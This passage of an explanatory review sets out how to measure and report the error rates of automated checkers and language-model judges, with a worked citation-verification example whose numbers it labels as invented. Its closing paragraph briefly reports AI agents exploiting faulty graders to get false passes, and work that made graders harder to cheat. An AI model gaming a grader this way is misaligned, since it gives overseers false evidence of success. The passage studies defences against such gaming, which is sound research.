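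The agent proposed 133 groups of tests. GPT-5.2 judged that 108 of them suited the scorer's purpose, and 77 remained after it also checked whether the generated texts made the intended change. The filtering therefore depends on another model's judgment. Still, the tests seem to measure something real. For one property, whether a summary is faithful to its source, their ranking of 11 judge models had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the ranking from human labels, compared with 0.10 for an older tool with a fixed set of changes.

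Metamorphic testing is most reliable where the rules of equivalence are strict, as in arithmetic. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) warns that a paraphrase can accidentally change a text's meaning. If a program then decides whether two outputs are "the same", its similarity score becomes part of the test.

### One-sided checks

Some checks can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. Xu and colleagues call such checks one-sided, and their training method never directly rewards an answer for passing one. On logic puzzles, they used a program that tested whether each answer had the right format and used only permitted values. Every answer it rejected was wrong, but so were 73% of the Qwen3-4B answers it accepted. When Qwen3-4B looked for errors in its own mathematics solutions, 96% of the solutions it rejected were wrong. But it caught only one in eight wrong solutions, and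 46% of the solutions it accepted were wrong.

The perfect record on puzzles assumes that each rule is a real requirement. A software test can break that assumption and reject good work if it requires a function name that the task never mentioned. Lean is one-sided in the opposite direction, because only its acceptances are conclusive.

The wording of a result should match what the check can establish.

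| Result | Too strong | Justified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A program passes 12 tests | "The program is correct" | "The program passed these 12 tests" |
| A formula passes a dimensional check | "The formula is right" | "The dimensions on both sides agree" |
| A title search finds nothing | "The work doesn't exist" | "We found no match in these two catalogues" |
| Lean rejects a proof | "The theorem is false" | "This proof doesn't establish the theorem" |
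| A judge finds no error | "Verified" | "The judge found no error; in tests it missed seven in eight" |

### Human review near the threshold

If a check produces a score, people can review the cases near the cut-off. With a title-similarity threshold of 0.90, for example, a librarian might look up every reference that scores between 0.85 and 0.95. This takes little work if few references fall in that range, but it misses mistakes outside it, such as a reference with a real title and invented authors, which scores 1.00. People therefore also need to read a random sample of the clear passes and fails.

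*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis tasks, includes such an audit. People regraded 225 answers that the judge had passed and 225 that it had failed, without seeing its verdicts. They found that the judge had passed 22 wrong answers and failed 9 right ones, which were 9% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones in the sample. But those rates depend on the even split between passes and fails. If the judge passes only 30% of all answers, the same findings imply that it passes 4% of wrong answers and fails 9% of right ones. Anyone who chooses audit cases by verdict has to reweight the results before reporting error rates.

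### What a report should state

A reader needs the items in this table to interpret a pass rate. The last column compares them with the reporting protocol that Gupta and Joshi propose for studies of training.

| Item | Why it matters | Gupta and Joshi's protocol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checker and version | An update can change verdicts | Included |
| Settings | Two configurations of one library can disagree | Included |
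| Specification | It defines a pass | Not listed |
| Coverage | The missing cases may be the bad ones | Included |
| Both error rates on real cases | One figure hides the direction of the errors | Included, at the start and end of training |
| Who made the reference labels | Labellers may share the checker's mistakes | Only that someone should audit the labels |
| How often the labellers agreed | It shows how many cases are contested | Not listed |

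Their protocol has additional requirements for training, such as a trusted reward to compare with the training reward, results from more than one model family, and released verdicts and code. It suits tasks with a fairly clear right answer. For a check on citations or writing quality, the specification and how well the labellers agree matter at least as much.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests legal question answering, reports its judge well. The judge and the human raters both accepted 61.2% of answers and both rejected 27.1%. The judge accepted 0.9% that the raters rejected, and rejected 10.8% that they accepted. These figures imply that the judge rejected 15% of the answers the raters accepted. A likely reason, according to the paper, is that it rejects some correct answers for not being specific enough. The paper also states that two of its authors made the human labels, with a kappa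 of 0.88.

Official guidance for AI is still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until March 2026 and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to build an evaluation or how to interpret its results.

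*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends giving unclear test results their own row in the results table. It also recommends a conservative calculation that counts every unclear result as an error. For a citation checker, this calculation would count a good citation that the checker left undecided as a false rejection, and a bad one as a false acceptance.

### Rewriting "98% of citations verified"

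In this example with invented numbers, a company advertises that its research assistant has "98% of citations verified", based on one run on 1,000 citations. The program could read 820 of the cited pages, and the other 180 were behind paywalls, blocked or empty. A language-model judge found full support for 640 citations, partial support for 164 and none for 16. The company got 98% (804 / 820) by counting partial support as a pass and leaving out the unread pages, but other rules would have been just as easy to defend.

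| | Leave out unread pages | Count all 1,000 citations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full or partial support passes | 98% | 80% |
| Only full support passes | 78% | 64% |

The company decides that customers want to know whether a page states everything in the sentence that cites it, so a citation passes only if the page supports the whole sentence. Two editors then label a random sample from each group, working separately and without seeing the program's verdicts.

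| Program's verdict | All citations | Editors' sample | Supported | Unsupported | Contested | Unreadable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | 640 | 160 | 144 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Fail | 180 | 90 | 9 | 75 | 6 | 0 |
| No verdict | 180 | 60 | 33 | 12 | 0 | 15 |

The editors read one in four of the passes, one in two of the fails and one in three of the undecided citations. Multiplying the rows by 4, 2 and 3 gives estimates for the whole set: 693 supported, 234 unsupported, 28 contested and 45 unreadable. Where the program gave a verdict and the editors could settle the case, it accepted 48 of 198 unsupported citations (24%) and rejected 18 of 594 supported ones (3%). The company can now write:

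> In November 2026 we ran version 2.1 of our checker on 1,000 citations, chosen at random from October's reports. A citation passes if the cited page states everything in the sentence that cites it. The checker passed 640, failed 180 and could not read the page for 180. Two of our editors separately labelled 310 of the citations. They agreed on 90% at first, and 10 citations remained contested after discussion. We estimate that 69% to 77% of the citations are supported, depending on the contested and unreadable cases, with a sampling error of about 3 points. The checker accepts about 24% of unsupported citations and rejects about 3% of supported ones. Our full rule, settings and verdicts are online.

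A sceptical customer could test this claim by reading 50 randomly chosen passes. If the claim is true, about four should be unsupported, and finding ten would be strong evidence against it.

### Objections

An extra category such as "inconclusive" can give people a way to avoid a hard judgment. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, asked 228 firearm examiners whether pairs of cartridge cases came from the same gun. When the guns were different, 99.1% of the examiners' definite answers were right. But examiners called 36% of those pairs inconclusive, so they correctly ruled out a match for only 63.5% of all the different-gun pairs. They called only 6.5% of the same-gun pairs inconclusive. Some examiners often used the category for different guns and others rarely or never did, so their use of it probably reflected their habits as well as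 the evidence.

Abolishing the inconclusive category could be worse than keeping it. In a 2023 test that Scurich and Albright discuss, about 19% of the answers on three difficult bullets were false matches, and a professional committee found that some examiners had guessed because they misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive results. It is better to report accuracy with and without the inconclusive cases, as Guyll and colleagues do. The laboratory in *Blind testing in firearms* requires examiners to record a reason for each inconclusive verdict, which a second examiner then reviews. AI checkers could use the same rule, as long as the reviewer examines the case before seeing the first verdict.

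Review is also slow. If each label takes four minutes, the two editors in the example need about 41 hours. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a language-model judge explicitly validated it against people. The time spent on review is reasonable for a company that advertises its accuracy, especially since it can reuse the labels until the checker or the material changes. A blogger who only wants to find dead links can skip most of this.

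Changing a grader breaks comparison with earlier scores. The usual solution is to run the old and new graders on the same saved outputs and publish both results, as the CORE-Bench leaderboard shows automatic scores beside hand-checked ones. This doesn't work if nobody kept the outputs, and it works badly for checks of links, because the linked pages may have changed. Keeping a grader with a known fault just to preserve a trend seems worse than changing it, since the fault can affect stronger models more.

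Using a language model as a judge largely just moves the judgment out of sight. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten models as judges, varying the instructions and the amount of reasoning. Each judge saw a difficult question, a model's answer and the correct answer. On average, the judges were right 96.5% of the time, but the kind of mistake they tended to make varied. Switching models changed the share of mistakes in which the judge passed a wrong answer by up to 56 percentage points, and more detailed instructions lowered that share by 29 points.

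A judge that is 96.5% accurate makes 21 mistakes on 600 questions. If two judges each make 21 mistakes, but the share that accept wrong answers differs by 56 percentage points, the same answers score about 4 points higher with one judge than with the other. That difference is small for many purposes but could reverse a close ranking. The accuracy figure may also be too high, because the judges' votes settled the reference labels for 553 of the 600 questions. A rigid rule can have larger errors, but anyone can read it. A developer who replaces such a rule with a language model should publish the model's version and instructions, and test it on labels that the judges didn't make.

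### Which remedies have been tested?

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Two-expert test and repeated revision | Recommended, with some published examples; none of the studies above compares it with skipping the step |
| Undecided verdicts | Tested on factual questions; error stayed within the limits, but coverage fell |
| Separate sub-checks | Mostly recommended |
| Metamorphic testing | Tested; it finds faults, and for one property it ranked judges much as human labels did |
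| Human review near the threshold | Recommended; Badshah and colleagues name it as the last step but did not carry it out |
| Results under several rules | Recommended and used in forensic research |
| Full reporting | Recommended for AI, with limited evidence from medicine |

In medicine, STARD is a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 papers in one radiology journal and found that fewer than 20% explained how they handled unclear results, although the checklist asks for this. Requiring the checklist may help. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* examined another journal, where the share of papers that stated their objectives and hypotheses rose from 12 of 39 in 2015 to 16 of 27 in 2019, after the checklist became compulsory. The study had no comparison journal, so it is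 hard to tell how much of the rise came from the requirement.

There is more direct evidence for repairing faulty graders. Gupta and Joshi describe a project that made the graders for AI agents harder to cheat, which cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing honest success. Another project repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. The evidence is more limited for training. Researchers have tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error, and only seven of the surveyed studies tried a defence against exploitable false passes during training.
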